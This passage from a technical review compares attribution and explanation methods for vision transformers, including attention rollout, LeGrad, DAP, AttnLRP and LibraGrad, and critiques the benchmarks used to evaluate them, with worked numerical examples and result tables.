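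For "dog", the products are 0.1 and 0.6 in the first layer and 0.3 and 0.2 in the second. Patch 2 gets 0.6 directly, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 through patch 1's token, and 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 through its own token, for a total of 1.10. The same calculation gives patch 1 a total of 0.45.

| Map | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, any class | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Rollout, any class | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 2021 rule, "cat" | 0.92 | 0 |
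| 2021 rule, "dog" | 0.45 | 1.10 |

Only the comparison within a row means anything, since the scores of the 2021 rule do not sum to a fixed total.

### What the weights leave out

An attention weight is a patch's share of the average computed for a token, but that average is taken over value vectors, which differ in length and direction. If patch 1's value vector is a tenth as long as patch 2's, a weight of 0.6 on patch 1 moves the class token less than a weight of 0.2 on patch 2. Rollout doesn't account for these differences or for the feed-forward layers (the MLP blocks), which transform every token after the attention step. The rollout maps of an ordinary and an adversarially trained transformer can therefore differ only if their attention matrices do. Training could change the value vectors and feed-forward layers considerably without changing the rollout maps.

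Gradient weighting restores more of this than its formula suggests. A head's output for token i is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector of token j, so

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = \Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial o_i}\Big)^{\!\top} A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The right-hand side is gradient times input for the message that token j sends to token i. It contains the value vector, and the derivative with respect to $o_i$ passes back through all later layers, including the feed-forward ones. The chaining step is cruder because it assumes that a feed-forward layer leaves each patch's share of a token unchanged. The product also counts only the content that patches send, and omits their influence on the attention weights through queries and keys.

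The map still omits negative evidence. In the example, patch 2 counts against "cat" but scores 0, the same as an irrelevant patch. The rule also discards negative products before averaging the heads, so if one head contributes 0.3 and another −0.3, the map shows 0.15 even though the two cancel to first order in the model.

*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) includes the token vectors in the formula. Its method, TokenTM, multiplies each attention weight by the length of the token's vector after the transformation divided by its length before. A second factor grows with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and can favour one token over another by a factor of at most e², about 7.4. For feed-forward layers, TokenTM applies a similar update that rescales each token's row of scores without moving information between patches.

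With DeiT, a plain vision transformer trained by a data-efficient recipe, TokenTM reached an mIoU of 64.2 per cent on the outlined ImageNet photographs, compared with 61.6 for the 2021 rule. In an ablation on ViT-Base, gradient-weighted attention chained through all layers gave 58.3, adding the length ratio gave 59.6, and adding the angle gave 60.3. The improvement is consistent but small, as expected if the gradients already contain much of the information about value vectors. Neither length nor angle depends on the class, so only the gradient can show when a long value vector points in a direction that adds nothing to the class score.

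### Gradients without the attention weights

LeGrad, by Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, drops the multiplication by attention altogether and uses the gradient as the map. For each layer $\ell$, it applies the model's final classifier to the average of that layer's tokens, which gives a provisional class score $s^\ell$. It then computes

$$E^\ell_j = \frac{1}{h\,(n+1)}\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial s^\ell}{\partial A^\ell_{ij}}\Big)^{\!+},$$

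where h is the number of heads and n the number of patches, and averages the result over the layers. One reason to drop the attention weights is that a few background patches often attract very large ones. Bousselham and colleagues found that these patches dominate raw attention maps and also leave marks in maps from the 2021 rule. If the weights on such a patch hardly affect the class score, their gradients are small and LeGrad suppresses it.

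Bousselham and colleagues ran the removal tests on a ViT-Base model trained on ImageNet, with maps for the correct class:

| Method | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.6 | 24.0 |
| Rollout | 53.1 | 20.1 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 55.1 | 16.4 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 55.7 | 16.8 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 14.1 |

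The differences are far larger on OpenImagesV7, which has labels for 5,827 classes. The model tested there was OpenCLIP, which matches images with text. LeGrad scored 48.4 on a version of mIoU computed from labelled points, compared with 8.8 for rollout and 5.9 for the 2021 rule. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which stretches each map to the range from 0 to 1 and marks everything above 0.5 as object. A single extreme background patch can therefore push the whole object below the threshold. On the outlined ImageNet photographs, LeGrad led the 2021 rule by 11 points in mIoU, which used the same threshold, but by only 4 points in average precision, which doesn't use a threshold.

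LeGrad's simplicity has two drawbacks. It measures how sensitive the score is to an attention weight, so it can highlight a patch that the model barely attends to. It also adds the layers up instead of chaining them, so it credits each token's content to the patch where the token started. In addition, the provisional scores from the early layers, which the model never uses as outputs, show how far the tokens already match the classifier at that depth. This match is related to the model's decision but is not the same thing.

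### A class signal inside rollout

*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) adds class information to rollout in a different way. Its method, DAP, first computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and rescales the patches' scores $d_j$ to run from 0 to 1. The class token gets a score of 1. DAP then multiplies each entry (i, j) of A + I by $d_i d_j$, divides every row by its sum, and chains the layers as rollout does. Dividing by the row sum cancels $d_i$, which is common to the whole row, so in effect DAP only weights the patch that sends the information. DAP also repeats Grad-CAM's mistakes, since the patch that Grad-CAM ranks lowest always gets a final score of zero.

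Jo and colleagues tested DAP on 800 images from ImageNet's training set. On ViT-Base, they restored the highest-scored regions first and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where higher is better. DAP scored 0.755, compared with 0.654 for rollout and 0.703 for Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method, but Grad-CAM alone reached 0.748 and LeGrad 0.754. On ViT-Large, LeGrad did better than DAP at both removing and restoring regions, and on the smallest model, ViT-Tiny, DAP did worse than ordinary rollout at both. Multiplying a finished rollout map by the Grad-CAM scores came close to DAP on class sensitivity and on how much confidence the top tenth of patches preserved. DAP's clearest advantage over Grad-CAM is a more concentrated map, which isn't evidence that the map is more faithful.

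### Is attention an explanation?

The dispute over attention as explanation began with language models. Abnar and Zuidema say it is wrong to equate attention with explanation, citing Jain and Wallace among others, but they also cite Wiegreffe and Pinter for the view that attention can offer plausible and meaningful interpretations. The objection is that attention weights describe how a layer mixes its tokens, while an explanation should show how that mixing affected the decision. Chefer and colleagues called it "myopic" to reduce an attention head to its weights, and a 2026 review by Eshghi and colleagues still listed the problem as a recurring gap.

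Gradient weighting is the main reply to the objection that a patch can receive heavy attention without affecting the class score. The product $A_{ij}\,\partial S_c/\partial A_{ij}$ estimates how much a message between patches contributed to the score for class $c$, so a heavily attended patch receives no attribution if its message leaves the score unchanged. This answers the objection within one layer, as far as a gradient can. It is a weaker answer across layers, because multiplying the layers' matrices after removing their negative entries does not follow from the chain rule, and the result has no comparable interpretation.

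It is less clear how class-specific the resulting maps are in practice. On FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds, Bousselham and colleagues report a target sensitivity of 0.95 for the 2020 method, 0.97 for LeGrad, 0.48 for Grad-CAM and 0 for rollout. Jo and colleagues instead compared each method's maps for the predicted class and the runner-up on ImageNet photographs. For ViT-Base, they report a class sensitivity of 0.027 for the 2020 method, 0.146 for LeGrad and 0.262 for Grad-CAM. They define class sensitivity as 1 − ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation of the two maps, but that expression cannot fall below 0.5, so the reported values are presumably (1 − ρ)/2. If so, the 2020 method's two maps had a correlation of about 0.95. The predicted class and the runner-up are often closely related, such as two breeds of dog, so a faithful method might well mark the same patches for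 both.

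## Formulas that correct the backward pass

Maps built from attention matrices discard negative evidence and omit the influence of queries and keys on the attention weights. Other methods leave the forward pass unchanged and alter only how they pass scores back from the class score to the pixels. They make these changes at layer normalisation, at the products inside attention and at some activation functions, where the total score would otherwise not be conserved. The resulting maps can contain negative scores and vary within a patch.

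### Attention weights and scales as constants

Ali and colleagues repair gradient times input by holding some quantities constant during the backward pass. They treat every attention weight $p_{ij}$ as if it were a fixed weight from training. The head then becomes a linear layer, and each output passes its relevance back in proportion to what each token sent:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j) .$$

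The formula applies to each component of the token vectors separately. Queries and keys receive no relevance because a constant weight does not depend on them.

In layer normalisation, they hold the scaling factor constant, so only the subtraction of the mean remains. For the first normalised component of the token (9, 3, 3, 1), gradient times input gave scores that summed to zero. With a constant scaling factor, the scores are 9/4, −1/4, −1/4 and −1/12, which sum to the component's value of 5/3. The last three are negative because raising any of those inputs raises the mean subtracted from the first.

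The method is easy to program. One command in each attention head and normalisation layer stops the gradient from passing through the quantity treated as constant, and ordinary gradient times input then produces the map. On short film reviews, each explanation took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 seconds without the change.

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on nine datasets: seven of text, one of molecules and one of handwritten digits. In one test they removed parts of the input, lowest absolute scores first, and measured the squared change in the model's output, which a good map keeps small. The rules cut this error from 2.10 to 1.56 on the short film reviews, but only from 18.06 to 17.49 on the digits. Using both rules gave the best result on all nine datasets, in this test and when adding parts to an empty input. Holding the attention weights constant was less reliable when used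 alone. On IMDB, a larger collection of film reviews, it scored 0.911 when adding parts, slightly below the 0.920 of plain gradient times input.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations used relevance rules only inside the attention blocks. They followed the ordinary gradient elsewhere, including in the feed-forward layers. The ordinary gradient multiplies the relevance at an activation function $g$ by $x\,g'(x)/g(x)$. For a ReLU with a positive input, this factor is 1. For the GELU, it is about 1.29 at x = 1 and −0.53 at x = −1, so the layer can inflate relevance or reverse its sign.

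### The rules of AttnLRP

Treating attention weights as constants also hides why the model attended to one patch rather than another. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives every operation in the transformer, including the softmax, its own rule for the backward pass.

For linear layers, they use the usual proportional rule of relevance propagation, stabilised by a small constant ε in the denominator. The layer's bias counts as an extra input, but its share of the relevance is not passed further back. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 5 and the bias contributes 1, a relevance of 5 is split into 3, 1 and 1. An activation function such as the GELU has one input and one output, so all its relevance passes through unchanged.

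A matrix product takes two steps. Each entry of a head's output is a sum of messages, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$, and the rule first divides the relevance among the messages in proportion to their size. It then gives half of each message's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp}) .$$

The value $V_{ip}$ gets the same expression, summed over j instead of p. Without the factor of 2, the two sides together would receive twice the relevance that arrived. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Both sides are equally necessary because the product is zero if either one is zero. The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys.

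At the softmax they approximate the function by a linear one at the actual input. With $x_i$ for the inputs and $s_i$ for the outputs, the rule is

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big) .$$

The linear approximation also has a constant part, which absorbs relevance like a bias, so the scores of the inputs need not sum to the relevance passed back from the output. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax over N zeros returns 1/N for each entry, which the inputs cannot account for. Earlier methods made the sums match, either by sharing the constant part equally among the inputs or by passing the relevance straight through. Both approaches can assign relevance to an input of zero, and the rule for the preceding layer then divides by that zero. In an example with the language model LLaMa 2, the scores stayed between −4 and 4 under AttnLRP but reached about 10¹⁵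 under both earlier approaches.

For layer normalisation, AttnLRP gives the same result as treating the scaling factor as constant, but derives it differently. Achtibat and colleagues expand the division around a token of zeros instead of the actual token. At zero, small changes to one component do not affect the others through the shared scale, so each component keeps its relevance.

### One attention head in numbers

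In a simple example, a head has two tokens, whose queries, keys and values are single numbers. Token 1's query is 1.1. The tokens' keys are 2 and 1, and their values are 4 and 8. The query–key products are 2.2 and 1.1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output for token 1 is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. If this output is the class score, the backward pass starts with a relevance of 5.

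The two messages are 3 and 2. AttnLRP splits each in half, so the values receive 1.5 and 1, and the attention weights also receive 1.5 and 1. The four scores sum to 5.

The softmax receives the 2.5 that went to the attention weights. Its first input gets 2.2 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.825, and its second gets 1.1 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.5) = 0.4125. The first score is negative because a stronger match with token 1 would shift attention from the value of 8 towards the value of 4. The two inputs get −0.4125 in total, and the remaining 2.9125 goes to the constant part.

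Each of these scores is again split in half, between query and key. The keys get −0.4125 and 0.20625, and the query gets their sum, −0.20625. If the linear maps that produce queries, keys and values have no biases, all of this relevance reaches the tokens. Token 1 gets 1.5 from its value, −0.4125 from its key and −0.20625 from its query, a total of 0.88125. Token 2 gets 1 + 0.20625 = 1.20625. These two totals and the 2.9125 absorbed at the softmax again add up to 5.

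| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Absorbed at the softmax | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.525 | 2.825 | 0 | 3.350 |
| Constant attention weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 0.881 | 1.206 | 2.913 | 5 |

Token 1 ranks first when the attention weights are held constant, and token 2 ranks first under AttnLRP. Both methods satisfy conservation if the constant part of the softmax counts as an input, so conservation is not a reason to prefer either one.

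Removing a token does not settle the matter either, because it can be done in more than one way. If the head could not attend to token 1, all the attention would go to token 2 and the output would rise from 5 to 8. Setting token 1's value to zero while keeping the weights would lower the output from 5 to 2. The score of 3 under constant weights matches the second experiment but has the wrong sign for the first, as does AttnLRP's smaller positive score. The title of *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) refers to this kind of mismatch between relevance scores and the effect of leaving out one input.

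### Different references, different divisions

The two rules differ in what they compare the head with. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, divide the change in a product relative to a reference state. If the factors a and b start at $a^0$ and $b^0$ and change by Δa and Δb, the first factor gets

$$R_a = b^0\,\Delta a + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b ,$$

and the second gets the mirror image. Token 1's message in the example is 0.75 × 4 = 3. With a reference of zero for both factors, each gets 1.5, as in AttnLRP. With a reference that already has the weight of 0.75 but a value of zero, the value gets all 3, as under constant attention weights. A reference with the value of 4 but a weight of zero would give all 3 to the weight. Every division sums to 3. Kakati and Puhan accordingly describe completeness relative to a reference as an accounting property, which by itself implies neither a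 unique attribution nor a faithful one.

AttnLRP's choice can make the map understate information that arrived through concentrated attention. Suppose a token gives all its attention to one patch, so the head copies that patch's value. The value gets half of the relevance. The other half goes to the attention weight, where the softmax rule reduces it to zero, because the weight is 1 and the two terms in the bracket cancel. Achtibat and colleagues note that a saturated softmax stops the flow in this way, but consider the problem solved inside attention because the value path still carries relevance. However, that path passes only half of the head's relevance to the patch, whereas a skip connection passes on all of its own.

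### Noise in vision transformers

On images, the stabilised rule produces noisy maps, because contributions that nearly cancel receive large scores of opposite sign, and many layers of this can drown the useful signal. Achtibat and colleagues saw no visible noise in language models but a great deal in vision transformers. For the latter they use the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to the contributions that have the same sign as the output. With $z_{ij}$ for the contribution of input i to a positive output $z_j$, and $z_{ij}^+$ for its positive part, the share of input i is

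$$\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j+\gamma\sum_k z_{kj}^+} .$$

Suppose contributions of 10 and −9 add up to an output of 1, which has a relevance of 1. The stabilised rule gives them scores of 10 and −9, γ = 0.05 gives 7 and −6, and γ = 0.25 gives about 3.6 and −2.6. As γ grows, the negative evidence fades and the scores approach 1 and 0.

The best settings were γ = 0.25 for the layer that turns patches into tokens and γ = 0.05 for the other linear layers outside attention. The linear layers inside the attention blocks kept the stabilised rule.

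Achtibat and colleagues tested the maps on 3,200 ImageNet photographs. They set pixels to zero in order of their scores, once from lowest to highest and once from highest to lowest, and recorded the class score as they went. The table gives the area between the two curves, where higher is better and a random map gets 0.01. ViT-Large is a bigger version of ViT-Base, and the number after each name is the patch size in pixels.

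| Method | ViT-Base/16 | ViT-Large/16 | ViT-Large/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Constant weights, stabilised rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Constant weights, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP with γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

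KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for about 100 image regions by running the model on 2,000 altered copies of the photograph. AttnLRP beat it using roughly the compute of one backward pass. Most of that success came from the γ-rule, which raised the constant-weight method's score on ViT-Base from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP's treatment of attention added only another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters.

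The attention rules matter more in language models. On next-word prediction with LLaMa 2, constant weights scored 7.85. AttnLRP's rules for attention raised the score to 9.49, and its rules for the model's feed-forward layers, which multiply two variable quantities, raised it to 10.93. In Mixtral 8x7b, which also routes tokens between alternative feed-forward layers, the highest-scored word belonged to the answer for 96 per cent of questions, up from 50 per cent.

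The vision scores call for some caution because Achtibat and colleagues chose their method's settings by a grid search that used the same kind of removal test. They also tuned rollout, the 2021 rule and two other competitors, but ran integrated gradients with default settings. The same settings worked best for all three models in the table, though Achtibat and colleagues do not expect this to hold for every model. Ordinary and adversarially trained transformers may therefore need different settings, which makes them harder to compare. A difference between their maps may come from the formula if each model gets its own γ, while a shared γ may suit only one of them. Computing maps at several values of γ would show whether a difference depends on this choice.

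### Pruned and rescaled gradients

Without the γ-rule, and ignoring ε, AttnLRP is gradient times input with a modified gradient. Halving the gradient of each factor in a product has the same effect as the equal split, and holding a scaling factor constant sets the gradient through it to zero. *LibraGrad* (Mehri et al., 2024) generalises this idea by pruning some backward paths and rescaling others, without changing the forward computation. Any gradient-based method can then use the balanced gradients.

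For the product 0.5 × 4, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 2, so the scores sum to twice the output. Blocking the gradient to the first factor gives scores of 0 and 2, and halving the gradient to both gives 1 and 1, so either correction makes the scores sum to the output of 2. The same approach works for the GELU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Holding this factor constant in the backward pass leaves the relevance unchanged.

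One test used MLP-Mixer-L, which divides images into patches but mixes them with feed-forward layers instead of attention. On a perturbation score where higher is better and random maps get 49.8, balanced gradients raised gradient times input from 61.8 to 79.3. The rules of Ali and colleagues reached 67.3 and integrated gradients 60.1. Balanced gradients improved Grad-CAM-like methods much less, raising one from 64.1 to 67.8 and another from 56.1 to 56.7.

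This network has no attention, so the gain must come from the other layers. The rules of Ali and colleagues already correct normalisation, so the remaining 12-point gap most likely comes from the activation functions. The result supports correcting the feed-forward layers of a transformer as well, but it is not evidence for any particular treatment of attention.

### A share of relevance for position

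A plain vision transformer adds a learned position vector $P_i$ to each patch vector $E_i$ before the first layer, and relevance methods usually report only the patch's share. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, prove that leaving out the position's share violates conservation at the input. Their remedy applies the stabilised rule to the addition:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i) ,$$

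where $z_i$ is the sum that enters the first layer. If the patch contributes 3 and the position 1 to some component with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2.

Many newer models use rotary embeddings instead, which rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. For these models, Bakish and colleagues assign the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. They collect these scores separately for each layer, so that scores from different layers cannot cancel. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its content and of its position over all layers.

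They tested the method on DeiT with removal tests and object outlines, and on language models including LLaMA 3. They report clear improvements over AttnLRP and say that position scores alone sometimes beat the best earlier methods. Their example maps look less fragmented and cover more of the object.

However, a position vector is the same for every photograph. A high position score shows that the model used a token's location, which is different from using the pixels there. Adding the two scores may outline the object better but make it harder to tell which pixels mattered. Dropping the negative scores at the end also means the finished map no longer satisfies conservation, even though the rules behind it do. Keeping the two maps separate would avoid both problems.

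### Attention designs with published rules

Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP for standard softmax attention, and all their vision experiments used plain vision transformers. In their benchmark, which covers seven transformers, Nishankar and colleagues ran AttnLRP only on ViT-Base. They class it as undefined for the other six, whose designs include attention within local windows, attention over a sparse grid, combinations of attention and convolution, and linear attention.

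For some of these designs, the obstacle seems to be more the software than the mathematics. Windowed attention, as in the Swin Transformer, still applies a softmax to query–key products, but only among patches in the same window. Spatial-reduction attention, as in the Pyramid Vision Transformer, shrinks the grid of keys and values before the usual steps. AttnLRP's rules don't need a class token, so in principle they could apply to both designs one operation at a time. Both designs would still need an implementation and a new choice of γ, and results from ViT-Base do not show how good the attribution maps would be.

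*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a method, which its title calls model-agnostic, that removes the need to write a special version of every layer. The method follows the record of elementary operations that the software keeps for computing gradients, and applies a relevance rule at each one. When it cannot yet complete a step, it stores the operation and its rule as a "promise" to resolve later. A suitable rule must still be chosen for every operation.

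Linear attention also poses a mathematical problem, because the equal split depends on the order of multiplication. It has no softmax, so its output is a product of queries, keys and values, apart from a normalising division. If queries are multiplied by keys first, the value gets half of the relevance, and the query and key get a quarter each. If keys are multiplied by values first, as linear attention does to save time, the query gets half. The map would therefore depend on a programming decision that does not affect the prediction.

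Kakati and Puhan address the same problem in VMamba, a state-space model that scans the image in four directions and carries information in a memory instead of using attention. One of its steps multiplies three variable factors. Their rule gives each factor a third of the part that depends on all three changing together, which equals the average over the three possible ways of grouping the factors. The rule could be a starting point for linear attention, although they developed it only for VMamba.

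They compared their method, MambaLIFT, on two sizes of VMamba with MambaLRP, an earlier method that holds several of these quantities constant. When they replaced the removed pixels with the mean colour, MambaLIFT was significantly more faithful on both models. When they used a blurred version of the image instead, it was equivalent to MambaLRP on the larger model and no worse on the smaller one. MambaLIFT's scores matched the change in the class score to within rounding error with both replacements, so exact conservation did not guarantee an advantage.

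## Benchmarks of attribution methods on transformers

Most scores for attribution methods designed for transformers come from the researchers who designed them, but two studies compare methods designed by others. Nishankar and colleagues measured mainly where the attribution maps fall in the picture. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, measured how well the maps match the model's behaviour. On plain vision transformers, Grad-CAM came first in Nishankar and colleagues' main test and eighth out of ten in Wu and colleagues' main test.

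### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base) was the only plain vision transformer. The others were Swin-B (windowed attention), PVT-v2 (a reduced grid of keys and values), MaxViT-S (alternating local blocks and a sparse grid), MobileViT-v2 (attention combined with convolution) and two sizes of EfficientViT (linear attention).

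The main test was the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the smallest rectangle around the object. The table gives the share of maps that scored a hit for some of the methods. A random point scored 0.61. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the image. LIME hides random groups of image regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

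| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Input gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – |
| Rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – |

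AttnLRP and rollout were the only two methods in the study made for transformers. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP came fourth, behind Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad, and rollout did little better than a random point.

Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods on each network and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.35, where identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones 0. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Only seven of the 28 pairs of networks include ResNet-50, so most of the disagreement is between transformers. A ranking from either a convolutional network or another transformer is therefore a poor guide to how the methods rank on a given transformer.

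The cause of Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT remains unclear. Nishankar and colleagues blame linear attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image. On 20 images, they found that the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much across the grid as in Swin. However, ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S also mix information across the whole image, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 and 1.00 on them. A month later, in *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) instead said that linear attention leaves no final feature map for Grad-CAM to use. This contradicts the August study, which confirmed that EfficientViT has a final map of 7 × 7 cells.

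### Rectangles, outlines and central objects

The pointing game is easy on these photographs because the rectangles cover 59 per cent of the image on average. A score of 1.00 means only that the point with the highest attribution always fell inside a large, usually central area.

Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured how much of each map's total score fell within the exact outline of the object. A random map would score 0.18, because the objects cover 18% of the image on average. No method scored above 0.60 on any network, and Grad-CAM, which had a perfect pointing score on Swin-B, scored only 0.51 on this measure. VarGrad, which maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

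On ViT-B/16, though, Grad-CAM kept its lead, with 0.56 against 0.44 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.40 for both SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Grad-CAM thus also locates objects better than plain gradient methods on this model when scored against exact outlines. These scores don't show how it compares with transformer formulas, because Nishankar and colleagues computed them for only six gradient and Grad-CAM methods.

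The HiLRP paper includes a control map, a fixed blob in the centre of the image that is the same for every photograph. Nishankar and colleagues found that this blob got the best average precision and intersection over union of all the maps they tested. They measured both against bounding boxes, so the result does not apply directly to tests that use exact object outlines. Even so, any localisation test on photographs with large central objects should include such a control.

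### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Where Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all cells of a feature map, Grad-CAM++ gives each cell its own weight. With $S''_{ij}$ and $S'''_{ij}$ for the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to cell (i, j) of feature map A, the weight is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{S''_{ij}}{2S''_{ij} + S'''_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}} .$$

The denominator can be close to zero. If the second derivative is 1, the weight is 10 when the last term is −1.9, 100 when it is −1.99, and −100 when it is −2.01. A tiny change to the image can therefore flip the sign of a very large weight.

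Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention makes such near-cancellations likely. Every patch affects the class score through the same softmax, so the last term combines many contributions of different signs. They say that under windowed attention, each cell depends on fewer others and the positive term dominates.

The stability score is the largest change in the attribution map across three slightly altered copies of each image, so lower scores mean a more stable map.

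| Network | Attention | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Swin-B | windowed | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| PVT-v2 | reduced grid | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| MaxViT-S | local and global | 0.29 | 1.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | global | 1.94 | 17.18 |

A second run on 100 images showed that a few extreme cases cause the high averages. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.0, a mean of 18.1 and a worst value of 523. It also failed to produce a usable map for 12 of the images on ViT-B/16 and 78 on MaxViT-S.

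The instability is real, but the comparison does not show that global attention causes it. On Swin-B and PVT-v2, both methods use the final feature map, which comes after the last attention layer, so the type of attention cannot affect the derivatives in the formula. These networks also average the final map, as Grad-CAM++ assumes. On ViT-B/16, both methods use the tokens before the last attention layer, and the averaging assumption fails. The layer's position could therefore explain the difference between Swin-B and ViT-B/16, although it does not explain the instability on MaxViT-S. Applying Grad-CAM++ before Swin's last attention layer would distinguish between the two explanations, as would recording the denominator.

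The second run also gave ordinary Grad-CAM an average of 0.27 on ViT-B/16 instead of 1.94. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the gap to a different implementation and choice of layer. Researchers could easily mistake a difference this large for an effect of adversarial training, so they would have to use the same code and layer for the adversarially trained and normally trained models.

Rollout had the best stability score on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, compared with 0.93 for AttnLRP. But Rollout's maps were nearly flat, so they had little structure that could change.

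### A faithfulness score that measures noise

Nishankar and colleagues tested faithfulness with a common measure called faithfulness correlation. It replaces random sets of pixels, one set at a time, and correlates the resulting changes in the model's output with each set's total attribution score. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 across all methods and networks, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

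In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues explain this by the robustness of modern networks, whose predictions hardly change when part of the image is removed. A simpler explanation is the measure's settings. Each set contained 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than 0.5%, and the measure used only 20 sets per image. A correlation computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23, almost exactly the spread they found from image to image.

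Larger deletions do affect transformers. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided images into large patches and deleted those whose removal did the most damage, which reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 81.4 to 57.9 per cent. The failure of faithfulness correlation is therefore evidence against these settings, as Nishankar and colleagues partly acknowledge in their August study. It is not evidence that all the methods are equally faithful.

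Nishankar and colleagues ran a second faithfulness measure, which removes pixels in larger steps. AttnLRP scored −0.025 on ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM 0.013 and rollout −0.120, and the best score was only 0.089. The differences between methods across networks were not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), and they call the result inconclusive.

### Other limits of the design

The networks had from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some of the differences between architectures. Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed, and their statistical tests left out AttnLRP and rollout because neither method ran on all eight networks.

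The number of images is also uncertain. The August study gives 1,000, but the HiLRP paper, which repeats most of the same pointing scores, gives 100 for the full benchmark. If faithfulness correlation is pure noise, its averages should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.007 for 1,000 images and 0.023 for 100. The standard deviation of the published averages is about 0.03, which fits 100 images better.

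The number of images affects how precisely Grad-CAM and AttnLRP can be compared on ViT-B/16. The gap between their scores is 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.03 for 1,000 images and about 0.09 for 100. The HiLRP paper reports a score of 0.78 for AttnLRP on the same network, which widens the gap but also shows that the score depends on details of the set-up.

Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every entry in the maps before scoring them. This treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. Suppose an AttnLRP map for the class "cat", on a photograph of a cat and a dog, has its highest score of 4 on the cat and its lowest of −5 on the dog. Taking absolute values moves the highest point from the cat to the dog, which counts as a miss. This step doesn't change Grad-CAM maps, because Grad-CAM already sets negative values to zero.

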